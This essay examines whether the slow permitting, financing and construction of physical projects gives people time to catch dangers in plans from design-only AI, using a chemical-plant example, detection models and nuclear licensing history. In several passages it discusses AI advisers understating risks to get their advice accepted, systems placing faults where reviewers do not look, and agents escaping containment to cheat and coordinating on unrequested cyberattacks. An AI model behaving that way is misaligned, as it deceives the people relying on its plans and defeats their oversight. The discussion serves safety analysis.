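# Permits, financing and procurement as a safety buffer for AI-generated plans

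## Design-only AI and the steps between a plan and a working thing

A design-only AI produces designs, plans or answers but takes no action in the world itself. It may draw a bridge, work out a route for making a drug or write the schedule for a building site, but people have to pour the concrete, buy the reagents and hire the crew. An AI agent, in contrast, carries out steps on its own, such as running code, sending messages or spending money.

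A finished plan still has to go through permits, fundraising, purchasing and building before it becomes a working thing. Implementation friction is everything that takes time or effort in these steps, which can last ten years or more for a power station or a new drug. Most people who pay for it regard it as waste. It may still be useful for AI safety, because if a dangerous plan takes years to carry out, people have years to notice and stop it. How much this helps depends on what people do during those years, and on how many years remain once AI also speeds up the paperwork.

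### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of an AI that only answers questions predates today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They worried that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals, and that nobody had found a general way to prevent this. Restricting the system to answers makes the problem smaller, but they still found considerable challenges, and much of the paper analyses methods of control.

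One difficulty with design-only AI is that people act on its answers. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. The operators first test it on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and get sensible-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether to build depends a good deal on how much the system has learned about people. A design that looks good probably is good if the system has learned a lot about transport but hardly anything about human judgement. If it has a model of what people approve of, the design may fit that model better than it fits the city, and the operators' audit is less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject and gets higher marks that are a worse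 measure of what the student knows.

They admit that a system without any model of people would be hard to build and hard to use. A transit network is for passengers, so even the task description contains facts about people. Keeping the system ignorant of people also has a safety drawback, because it rules out much of the close supervision through which the system would learn about its supervisors.

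Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, was more optimistic. He treated engineering design as a service that a set of specialised components could provide. One component turns the client's wishes into a specification, others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them, and people choose among the results. No component has the task of bringing about some state of the world. He also gave a fairly exact condition under which advice turns into manipulation. Suppose developers train an advisory system on the results its advice produces, and count refused advice as worth zero. Its expected score is then a product:

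expected score = P(client accepts) × E(value of the result, given acceptance)

Better advice raises the second factor, the value of the outcome if the action is taken. Understating the risks raises the first, the likelihood that the action is taken, so the training rewards that too. If developers score the system only on the second factor, it gains nothing from persuasion, because that value does not depend on how likely the action is. Drexler did not think this fully solved the problem, since developers who compete for customers have a reason to offer the most appealing advice.

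Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed the most developed recent version, the "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which returns the probability that a candidate answer to a question is true. The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. It argues that a loss of human control requires all three, so removing any one should remove most of the risk. The design aims to eliminate goal-directedness and also reduces affordances for redundancy.

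Work on the proposal continues at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit led by Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for a predictor whose training never rewards it for the real-world consequences of its answers. The argument holds only under stated conditions, and it comes from the group that wants to build the system. Meanwhile, the behavior of existing agents has made them look worse. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* pointed to agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated on cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

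### The buffer claim

These proposals rely for safety mainly on how developers build the AI. The buffer claim relies on constraints outside it, and its strongest form is as follows. A design-only AI changes nothing until people act on its output, and for any large physical project they must act through slow institutions. While the project waits, engineers, officials, lenders and neighbours see the plan, and each has their own reasons to distrust it. Reviewers have years to examine a design that the AI may have produced in an afternoon. They do not need to be able to design the thing themselves, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject it, and they can use other AI systems to search for that flaw. Stopping early wastes little money because little has been built. The buffer does not depend on an honest AI or a decent user, because everyone has to wait for permits.

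Drexler came close to this view when he distinguished fast decisions from slow ones. He argued that speed pushes people to hand control to machines in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but that in high-level strategy humans will have "both time and good reason" to weigh an AI's suggestions. He pointed out that law and institutional rules already require human oversight in biomedical research. But he also wrote that effective oversight is "not enough to avoid enormous problems", because people can get what they think they want and still be harmed by it.

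Lead time is the calendar time a stage takes from start to finish. The safety buffer is the part of the lead time in which somebody could still find a danger and stop the plan. It ends at the point of no return, after which stopping no longer prevents the harm. These terms apply to the delay before a single plan takes effect, not to the broader question of whether AI spreads slowly through society.

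### A chemical plant from drawings to start-up

Suppose a mid-sized company asks a design-only AI to design a plant that makes a solvent for battery factories. The company, plant and durations are made up, but the order of events is typical.

When the drawings are finished, the company's process engineers hold a three-week hazard and operability study. In a series of meetings, a team goes through the drawings pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if the flow stopped, reversed or became too hot. The team is looking for possible accidents, and it sees more of the design than anyone involved later.

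The permit takes sixteen months. Environmental officials read about emissions to air and water, the quantity of hazardous material on site and the emergency plan. The planning authority looks at traffic, noise and the distance to the nearest houses, while the neighbours get a summary and a hearing. All of them rely on the company's application, which the same AI may have helped write and which leaves out most of the control software.

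Financing starts in month 6 and closes in month 18, because the bank won't release money before the permit arrives. The bank hires an outside engineer to judge whether the plant will reach its promised output on budget and repay the loan. The insurer wants to know how large the worst fire or explosion could be. Neither has much reason to ask what else the plant could make.

Purchasing splits the plan among suppliers, and each checks that it can deliver its own part. The reactor manufacturer, which delivers in month 32, sees a pressure, a temperature and an alloy, while the valve supplier sees a list of valves. Some corrosion-resistant equipment could also be used to make chemical weapons, and if it crosses a border, export-control officials in many countries will ask who the buyer is and what the equipment is for. This is the most direct check on intentions in the whole process.

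Construction runs from month 20 to month 44. Inspectors check foundations, welds and pressure vessels against the drawings and the building codes. They look for departures from the plan, so if the plan itself contains a mistake, the contractors will build it as drawn and the inspectors will pass it.

Start-up takes the last five months. The commissioning team fills the pipes with water, tests the alarms and then gradually brings in the real chemicals. The team can watch the whole plant run, whereas almost everyone before them judged documents or single parts.

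The five stages after the study add up to 71 months, but they overlap, so the plant is running after 49. The critical path, the chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before, determines the total. These steps are the permit, the closing of the loan, the delivery of the reactors, the building work around them, and start-up. A faster hearing on traffic would not shorten the schedule if the emissions review still took sixteen months.

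### Time, examination and the power to stop

The forty-nine months may include little actual scrutiny. The permit file, for example, might get forty hours of an official's attention and spend the rest of its sixteen months in a queue. A longer wait gives people more opportunity to look, but how much it improves the odds of discovery depends on whether anyone is looking and for what.

Examination can also take place without delaying a project. Drexler distinguished participation, where people act inside a process and may slow it down, from monitoring, where they watch from outside and step in when something looks wrong. Monitoring need not cause delay. He was writing about basic AI research and treated applications in the outside world as a separate problem, but the distinction applies here too. A regulator could in principle read the plant's control software while the contractors build, without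 adding any time. A backlog at the permit office adds months in which nobody learns anything about the reactor.

Stop authority is the legal or practical power to halt a plan once somebody has found a danger. Some of it comes from checkpoints, which a plan cannot pass until a named person or body approves it. The permit is a checkpoint with the force of law. The bank's refusal is weaker, since another bank may lend. An engineer at the reactor manufacturer who finds the pressure-relief line oddly narrow can call the client or turn down the order, but a competitor may then take it. The planning committee can stop the whole project but may never see a drawing of the reactor. The company's own engineers know the design best, but their managers can overrule them. Stopping a dangerous plan therefore depends a good deal on whether the person who notices the danger can alert someone with the power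 to act.

The length of the safety buffer also depends on the type of danger, even when the lead time is the same. If a fault is visible in the drawings, people have nearly four years to catch it, from the first day until the first run with real chemicals, although stopping becomes expensive once the company has paid for the reactors. If a fault shows only in the live reaction, they have perhaps a few days during start-up, or a few minutes.

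### Error, misuse and built-in harm

The reviewers' task depends on how the danger got into the plan. The simplest case is an honest design error, such as the AI making the relief line too narrow for the fastest reaction that could occur in the vessel. Nobody wants the fault or is hiding it. The owner, the bank and the insurer would all lose money from it, so they have good reason to pay for the search. The buffer claim is most plausible here.

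Review has a side effect that Kumar and Garrabrant described for the testing of AI systems. When auditors reject a flawed output, the developers adjust the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours outputs that pass, including some with flaws the auditors cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges directly. A company that resubmits a permit application until it passes creates a similar pressure.

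A user with a harmful aim is a different problem. If the owner wants the plant in order to make a poison, a design that does so is sound, and a search for faults will find none. Bengio and colleagues list designing bioweapons and optimising explosive devices among the possible misuses of a Scientist AI. They propose that the system estimate the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and withhold the answer when the estimate exceeds a threshold. They add that technical measures will not be sufficient without legislation and treaties. The buffer is weaker against such a user because he writes the application, chooses the site and can look for a plan that needs no permit. He can also remove much of the waiting by connecting the system to a program that keeps asking what to do next and carries out each answer, which turns the design-only AI into an agent.

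The remaining possibility is that the system itself builds in a harm that nobody involved wants. The plant's control software might, under some rare combination of readings, shut off the cooling and the alarms together. It is not obvious how a system without goals would produce such a flaw. Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways it could happen when people ask for plans of action and not only for probabilities. Selecting the plans most likely to succeed may come to resemble maximising a reward, with the same dangers. And when a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search for a plan may find a loophole in them. They propose countermeasures to both. Drexler expected less trouble of this sort from systems made of narrow components, because work outside the assigned task reduces efficiency and developers would select against it.

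If it does happen, the usual checks will be poorly suited to catching the harm. Honest errors fall in random places, and a malicious owner has to hide his purpose with ordinary human skill, usually with help from employees who might talk. A system with a good model of its reviewers could produce a plan whose fault lies exactly where they don't look. It could build that model from public documents, such as building codes and the standard questions of a hazard study. Two more years of the same inspections would add little protection against such a fault, but a different method of inspection, even a quick one, might add more.

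## When waiting time lets people find a danger

Delay protects against a dangerous plan only when several conditions all hold. A competent person with the right documents must be able to recognise the danger before the plan takes effect. Somebody must be looking for it, or knowledge must arrive from outside, as it did when European doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects while the American application was still pending. The finding must then reach someone with the authority to stop the plan before it is too late.

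A long lead time helps more with some of these conditions than with others. Most directly, it delays the point of no return. It also allows more time for outside knowledge to emerge. In the chemical plant example, a new toxicity study of the solvent could appear in the third year and reveal a danger that no reviewer could have seen in the first. But extra years do not by themselves make anyone open the file or pass on a warning.

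### A simple model of detection

The model below is an invented illustration, and none of its numbers are measurements. It gives the chance that somebody finds a danger that is present in a plan:

P(caught) = d × (1 − e^−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …))

- d is the share of dangers that anyone could recognise with the knowledge and documents at hand.
- r is the detection rate of a stage, roughly the chance per year that someone recognises a danger that is present and recognisable. The small numbers tell the stages apart.
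- t is the length of a stage in years, counted only up to the point of no return.
- e is the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

The exponential comes from assuming a steady rate of discovery, r. In each short stretch of time, reviewers find a fixed proportion of the recognisable dangers still hidden, so a share e^−rt is left after t years. The next stage works on what the first one missed, so the shares multiply and the exponents add. A rate of 0.6 per year gives a 45% chance of discovery within a year, rather than 60%, because the rate applies only to the dangers still hidden, and fewer remain as the year goes on. At low rates, the two figures are nearly equal.

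Adding the exponents also assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that a building inspector is as likely to notice a danger the permit office missed as any other recognisable danger.

Suppose d is 0.6, and the plan goes through two years of review at a rate of 0.6 and six years of construction at a rate of 0.05.

| Case | r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ | P(caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Full eight years | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 47% |
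| One year of review cut | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 36% |
| One year of construction cut | 1.2 + 0.25 = 1.45 | 46% |
| Full eight years, but a flood of plans lowers the review rate to 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 30% |

With these numbers, one year of review does as much to find dangers as twelve years of construction. Finishing the review a year early lowers the chance of finding a danger by eleven percentage points, while finishing construction a year early barely changes it. Overloading the reviewers lowers the chance more than halving their time does, even though the schedule looks the same from outside. The chance never rises above 60%, however long the wait, because reviewers would not recognise the other 40% of dangers.

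The 47% figure is the chance of catching the danger, which is higher than the chance of stopping the plan. If managers overrule or lose one warning in three, the chance of stopping it is 31%. An early point of no return has a smaller effect here. If the harm is the draining of a wetland on the first day of construction, the six building years no longer count, and the chance of catching the danger in time is 42%.

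One can turn the model around and ask what to believe when eight years pass without an alarm. If 5% of such plans contain a danger at the start, Bayes' rule gives

0.05 × 0.53 / (0.05 × 0.53 + 0.95) ≈ 2.7%

where 0.53 is the chance that a danger that is present stays hidden. So eight quiet years remove a little less than half of the original suspicion. A lender or minister who treats them as proof of safety is giving them too much weight.

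### Overloaded reviewers

A long wait for an American patent can involve little examination. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied what examiners do when they get less time per application. An applicant may wait several years for a decision, but the examiner spends an average of nineteen hours on the case.

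The Patent Office sets these hours by technical field and pay grade, and most promotions reduce them by ten to fifteen percent. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents starts with about 45 hours per application at a lower grade and gets about 23 at the top grade. Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners through such promotions, using 1.4 million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign cases at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't simply receive better applications. As the hours fell by roughly half, grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected applications for obviousness, which takes the most work to establish.

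This evidence concerns legal validity, not physical danger. A higher grant rate alone does not prove that the extra patents are bad, but their owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less. The last promotions also free examiners from a senior colleague's review, which could explain part of the rise at the top grades, but earlier promotions shorten examination time without removing that review.

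The legal default probably matters a great deal. A patent examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent, so a shortage of review time leads to approvals. If the applicant has to prove that a plan is safe, a shortage is more likely to cause a backlog.

Suppose that, in the model, the number of plans triples, the permit office hires nobody, and detection rises in proportion to the hours spent on a file. If the office must still answer within two years, each file gets a third of the hours and the review rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 per year, as in the last row of the table. If there is no deadline and the office keeps its old standard, the wait might grow to six years. The rate is again 0.2 per year, but over six years the total is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, the same as before the increase. Applicants then wait three times as long for the same protection, so a long lead time may reflect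 a queue rather than more review.

This kind of flood is plausible once designs cost almost nothing to produce. Academic reviewing is already under strain. The 2026 edition of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 19,814 submissions, and Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, estimates that they required about 80,000 review reports. Other venues also struggle to find reviewers.

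### What a year of waiting is worth

Waiting costs money and postpones whatever good the project would do, but it can also give people useful information. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision quasi-option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea. In the standard case, people can develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Preserving it keeps both choices open, because they can still develop the land later but can't undo development.

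The gain comes from choosing after the news and not before it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between two quantities. In simplified notation:

value of waiting for news = E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build])

E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected value when people learn the truth before picking the better option. The second is the expected value when they pick whichever option looks better on average, given what they know today. The first can never be smaller than the second.

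A project might yield 100 with probability 0.95 and lose 1,000 with probability 0.05. Building at once has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. With perfect information, people would build it only if it were safe, for an expected value of 95. Perfect information is therefore worth 95 − 45 = 50.

Now suppose waiting a year costs 10 and has probability q of revealing the danger, if there is one. If it does, people cancel the project and lose only the cost of the wait. Waiting is worth 95 − 50(1 − q) − 10, or 35 + 50q. This exceeds 45, making the wait worthwhile, only if q is above 0.2.

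The detection model gives values for q. With d at 0.6, a year of review at a rate of 0.6 reveals a danger 27% of the time and is worth the wait. A year with overloaded reviewers, at a rate of 0.2, reveals it 11% of the time, and a year of construction only 3%. Neither would be enough reason to add a delay. Even with the good reviewers, a second year isn't worth the wait, because they have already found many of the dangers they can find. The extra information is worth about 7, less than the 10 lost to the delay.

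A larger possible loss makes information more valuable, but it also changes what people should do without that information. If the loss were 10,000, building at once would have an expected value of −405, so the sensible default would be not to build. Going ahead after a year of waiting would be worthwhile only if the wait revealed the danger more than 83% of the time. No review could do that, however long it lasted, because 40% of dangers are unrecognisable. The right decision is to drop such a project unless somebody finds a way to make more of the dangers recognisable.

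Fisher's analysis contains two of the conditions at the start of this section. The option to postpone has value only because people learn while they wait and can still change course in response. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, likewise notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. It adds that delay can also do harm. Postponing climate policy, for instance, avoids spending that nobody can recover, but lets warming continue. Quasi-option value has rarely been measured in practice. One study of Costa Rican forests cited in the chapter found that it justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

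### Dangers that appear only in use

In the original theory, information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. For example, biologists can study whether a wild plant has medicinal uses without anyone clearing the forest. In dependent learning, people have to go ahead, at least in part, to find out, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for environmental decisions, but added that the information usually costs money and arrives only if somebody seeks it out.

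The same disagreement has come up over how fast society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that can learn about the risks of a new technology over time, and concludes that it should adopt the technology gradually. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the case for delay depends heavily on how society learns about the risks.

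In his model, a planner starts with a probability μ that the technology is harmful and chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the planner gets a warning with probability x. After a period without a warning, the planner's probability of harm becomes

μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ))

This is the same calculation as for the eight quiet years, with adoption in place of review. If x is zero, the result is μ again, and the planner gains nothing by waiting. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", where a fixed probability of a warning replaces x and knowledge grows without any adoption. If adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours moving faster, sometimes even for a planner who expects net harm at first. Irreversible adoption gives the planner a reason for caution, and a small initial step may be best.

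For physical projects, staged exposure means trying a plan on a small scale first so that a failure harms few people. A pilot plant may reveal a runaway reaction that another year of studying the drawings would not. How much people learn this way depends on how large a trial must be to reveal the danger. A drug that injures one patient in ten thousand will probably look safe in a trial of three hundred.

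### Shared blind spots and borrowed approvals

The model's most optimistic assumption is independence. Two reviewers who each miss half of the dangers will together miss a quarter if their mistakes are unrelated. If they went to the same school, use the same checklist and overlook the same things, they will together still miss half, and the second reviewer adds no safety.

Even a single team is less likely to catch a danger when some dangers are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the recognisable dangers are easy, with a review rate of 1.1, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1. The average is still 0.6, but the chance of catching a danger over the full eight years drops from 47% to 39%. The reviewers find most of the easy dangers in the first year, then spend much of the second reviewing plans whose remaining faults they are bad at seeing.

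AI reviewers could relieve an overloaded office, but they may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the plan. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, in software, a reviewing model from the same family as the one that wrote the code has similar training and, without an outside specification, can only compare the code with itself. The chance that both models miss a fault then approaches the chance that one model alone misses it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make correlated mistakes, more so when they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other than their separate scores suggest.

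*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, since two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

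Reviews also become less independent when reviewers rely on earlier approvals. A bank that sees a valid permit has little reason to recheck the emissions calculation. Suppose two agencies each take one of the two review years, and the second treats the first one's approval as settled, so that its detection rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The chance of catching a danger is then 38%, compared with 36% without the second agency, even though the plan officially goes through two reviews.

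Song describes a small pilot in which AI reviewers worked in a chain, and the later ones agreed with the earlier conclusions when they could see them. The pilot comes from an earlier preprint that was not peer reviewed, and Song does not rely on it. Still, it suggests that the second reviewer could read the plan before reading the first reviewer's verdict, which would add no time to the schedule.

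### Detection rates without measurements

The detection rates in the worked example are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. Software security is one of the few fields where researchers have measured something similar. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long security flaws stay in open-source programs, from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it. Across 5,914 recorded flaws in 11 projects, the average was about four years. It was about two years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

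The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as the detection model assumes. An average lifetime of four years corresponds to a detection rate of 0.25 per year; the rate was about 0.5 for Chromium and 0.14 for OpenSSL. But these programs were already in use, attackers and researchers were probing them, and anyone could read the code. Far fewer people read a chemical plant's control software before start-up. The figures also exclude undiscovered flaws, so the true rate for all flaws is lower.

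Planting errors avoids that last problem, because the experimenter knows how many there are. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 conference papers, after checking that each was detectable, and had two AI models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the claims. Changing what the reviewers looked for therefore nearly doubled detection without a longer review period. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model found any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend, so more reviews of that kind by the same pair would probably have missed them too. Both were older open-weight models, well behind the best systems of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current AI reviewers could do.

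No comparable figures seem to exist for permit offices, lenders or building inspectors, but a regulator could run the same kind of test on people by adding fictitious applications with known faults to the permit queue and counting how many the officials find. This would give a usable estimate of r but not of d, because the experimenters can only plant dangers they already know how to recognise.

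## Nuclear licensing

Nobody seems to have measured what share of faults American reactor licensing catches. But the process has a long history, and for some plants it is clear who found a fault, when they found it and whether anyone could still stop the project.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, has more power to stop a project than anyone in the chemical plant example. The president appoints up to five commissioners, who make the final decision on new reactors. The applicant has to show that the plant will be safe, so the agency can refuse a licence without proving that the plant is unsafe.

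Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, and the dangerous material builds up once the reactor runs. The point of no return for a radiation accident therefore comes no earlier than the first start-up, so the years of construction count towards the safety buffer. However, stopping the project becomes very expensive long before then.

### From first talks to an operating licence

Most developers of new designs now get a construction permit first and apply for an operating licence later, usually while they build. They can instead apply for a combined licence, which covers both, and show at the end that they built what the licence describes. Part 53, a new optional set of rules, became final in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) explains that it lets designers show that a plant performs safely, whereas the older rules prescribe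 features suited to conventional water-cooled reactors.

A developer usually talks to the NRC's staff long before it applies. The staff comment on draft reports about matters such as the fuel or the computer models of accidents. They can't reject the project before there is an application, but they can tell the developer which arguments are unlikely to succeed. These talks may last much longer than the formal review. X-energy, which designed the reactors for the Long Mott plant in Texas, had worked with the agency since 2018, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*, and the application followed in 2025.

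Once the application arrives, the staff spend about two months checking whether it is complete enough to review, and they can refuse to accept it. The engineering review starts after this paperwork check.

The safety evaluation is the main technical examination. Staff engineers study how the reactor would behave if pumps failed or pipes broke, whether the site is at risk of floods or earthquakes, and how the applicant will control the quality of its work. They question the applicant and may run their own calculations. For a construction permit, they review a preliminary design, and the rules let the applicant leave some technical details until it applies for an operating licence. The staff can withhold a favourable finding and can deny an application that lacks essential information.

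A separate team looks at the plant's effects on water, wildlife and people nearby, and compares it with alternatives. Environmental law requires the agency to consider these effects but does not require it to choose the least harmful option. When a poor environmental review has stopped a project, it has mostly been through the courts.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards then gives a second technical opinion. Its members are outside experts in fields such as reactor physics and materials. They read the application and the staff's evaluation, question the applicant and the staff in meetings, and write to the commissioners. They can't veto a reactor, but a commissioner who ignores a critical letter has to explain why.

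People who could be affected by the plant can ask for a contested hearing. They must raise a specific objection, called a contention, and a panel of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit it. The panel can rule against the licence or attach conditions, and either side can appeal to the commissioners. Until the end of 2026, the law required a hearing on every construction permit, even when nobody objected. In these uncontested hearings, the commissioners asked whether their own staff had done the review properly.

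If the commissioners are satisfied, they authorise the construction permit. NRC inspectors then monitor the building work and can order the company to stop. Before loading fuel, the company needs an operating licence. The staff and the advisory committee review the final design, and members of the public can object again. This stage is the most useful checkpoint for catching faults in the finished design, but the operating licence is also the hardest approval to refuse, because by then the owner may have spent billions of dollars.

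### Vogtle and the permits of 2026

Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, are the standard example of the older, slower system. The Southern Company applied for site approval in 2006 and for combined licences in March 2008, which the NRC issued in February 2012.

The reviewers found problems during those years. In October 2009 the staff told Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, that it had not shown that the shield building, the outer structure around the steel containment, would survive loads such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Westinghouse changed its design. The Fukushima accident in March 2011, while the licences were still pending, gave the commissioners new evidence about floods and long power failures, but they disagreed about how to respond. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the licences because they did not bind the company to make the safety changes he expected after Fukushima,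 but the other four commissioners outvoted him. A month later, the agency ordered a first set of changes through a separate process.

Construction took much longer than the review. Southern had expected to start the reactors in 2016 and 2017, but they entered service in 2023 and 2024. In 2021 inspectors found that workers had installed electrical cables in Unit 3 without the required separation between safety systems and other equipment. Building inspectors are best at finding this sort of fault, where the work departs from the plan.

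The table compares Vogtle's dates with those of the three construction permits of 2026.

| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | Kemmerer | Clinch River | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC accepts the application | May 2008 | May 2024 | July 2025 | May 2025 |
| Staff finish the safety evaluation | August 2011 | December 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Approval | February 2012 | March 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
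| Months from acceptance to approval | 44 | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| What the company may do | Build and operate | Build | Build | Build |

TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, is the first reactor without water cooling that the NRC has approved for construction in more than 40 years, according to the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026). The agency said the staff's technical review took less than 18 months. The original schedule had allowed 27 months, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*. In July 2025 the agency set a new target of the end of that year. It missed that target by about three months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, but still finished five months before the original date.

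The review for Clinch River, in Tennessee, was even faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, wants to build a 300-megawatt reactor there, and the NRC approved the construction permit in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that the site already had an early site permit from 2019. The design is also a smaller boiling-water reactor, a type the utility already operates. The staff therefore had less new material to understand than at Kemmerer.

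The permit review for Long Mott, where four gas-cooled reactors would supply steam and power to a Dow chemical plant, kept to an 18-month schedule. The permit came on 9 November 2026, though Dow has yet to decide whether to build. Part of the time saved came from a lighter environmental review. A full environmental impact statement took three to six years for earlier commercial plants and 18 months for Kemmerer, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. For Long Mott, the NRC first wrote a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether the project would have significant effects, which would have required a full statement. It found none and finished in under a year.

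The drop from 44 months to 14 or 18 overstates the acceleration. Vogtle's licences covered both building and operating, while the three new plants still need a second review. Long Mott's 18 months also exclude seven years of earlier talks. Some of the time saved had probably involved little scrutiny. At Vogtle, six months passed between the end of the staff's safety evaluation and the licences, partly because the agency still had to finish approving the reactor design. At Long Mott, the gap was about a month.

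The remaining lead time is still long. BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor* puts the projected start of commercial operation at Clinch River in December 2033, more than seven years after the permit. People could still find a mistake that the staff missed in 2026 during detailed design, construction or the operating licence review. Whether they do depends on how closely they look, and older cases give some idea of how closely that is.

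### Bodega Bay, Diablo Canyon, San Onofre and Oklo

In the early 1960s the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) planned a reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco and very close to the San Andreas fault. It had already begun to dig when it applied for a construction permit at the end of 1962. Local opponents brought in their own experts, and in 1963 government geologists found a fault running through the reactor pit. PG&E proposed a foundation that would let the ground shift beneath the building. The advisory committee thought the plant could be safe, but the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, objected that nobody had shown such a foundation would work. PG&E withdrew in October 1964.

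Much as the buffer claim predicts, the wait for a permit gave the opponents and geologists time to investigate and report their findings before the agency issued one. But waiting alone would not have exposed the fault in the pit. Someone had to dig to find it, which makes this a case of dependent learning. It was also fortunate that the two groups of reviewers did not make the same mistake, because the project might have gone ahead if the agency had relied on the advisory committee alone.

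PG&E's next big project, Diablo Canyon, shows what a long review can miss. The company got its first construction permit there in 1968. A few years later, oil company geologists described the Hosgri, a large offshore fault that nobody had considered in the original design. PG&E had to recalculate the earthquake loads and strengthen the plant. So far the long lead time had helped, because the fault was found before the reactor ran.

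The new calculations also contained a mistake. The two units are mirror images, and engineers had used a drawing of one unit to calculate earthquake loads on equipment in the other. The NRC staff, the advisory committee and a hearing panel had spent years reviewing the plant's earthquake safety without noticing the mistake. PG&E found and reported it within days of the NRC issuing a low-power licence for Unit 1 in September 1981.

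The discovery still came before workers had loaded the fuel. The NRC suspended the licence in November and required an independent check of the design, which soon found similar errors. PG&E could not load fuel until 1983 and received a full-power licence in 1984. The earlier reviewers had mostly debated how strong an earthquake to assume and which methods to use. Few of them would have traced a particular load back to its drawing, so another year of the same debate would probably not have exposed the mistake.

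Southern California Edison ordered replacement steam generators for two operating reactors at San Onofre, California, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004 and installed them between 2009 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and heats clean water outside them. Mitsubishi's computer model greatly underestimated how fast steam would flow around the tubes. In operation, the tubes vibrated and wore against each other. In January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak after less than a year of use. Eight tubes in that unit, including the leaking one, then failed pressure tests.

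The NRC lets the owner of a licensed plant make some changes without prior approval, as long as they don't significantly affect the safety analysis. Edison judged that the new generators qualified. It sought amendments for some related technical limits but not a full licence amendment for the replacement. The NRC therefore did not fully review the new design in the roughly seven years between the order and the leak. Reviewers might have caught the error in the steam calculation, but they might also have accepted the result of an established computer program.

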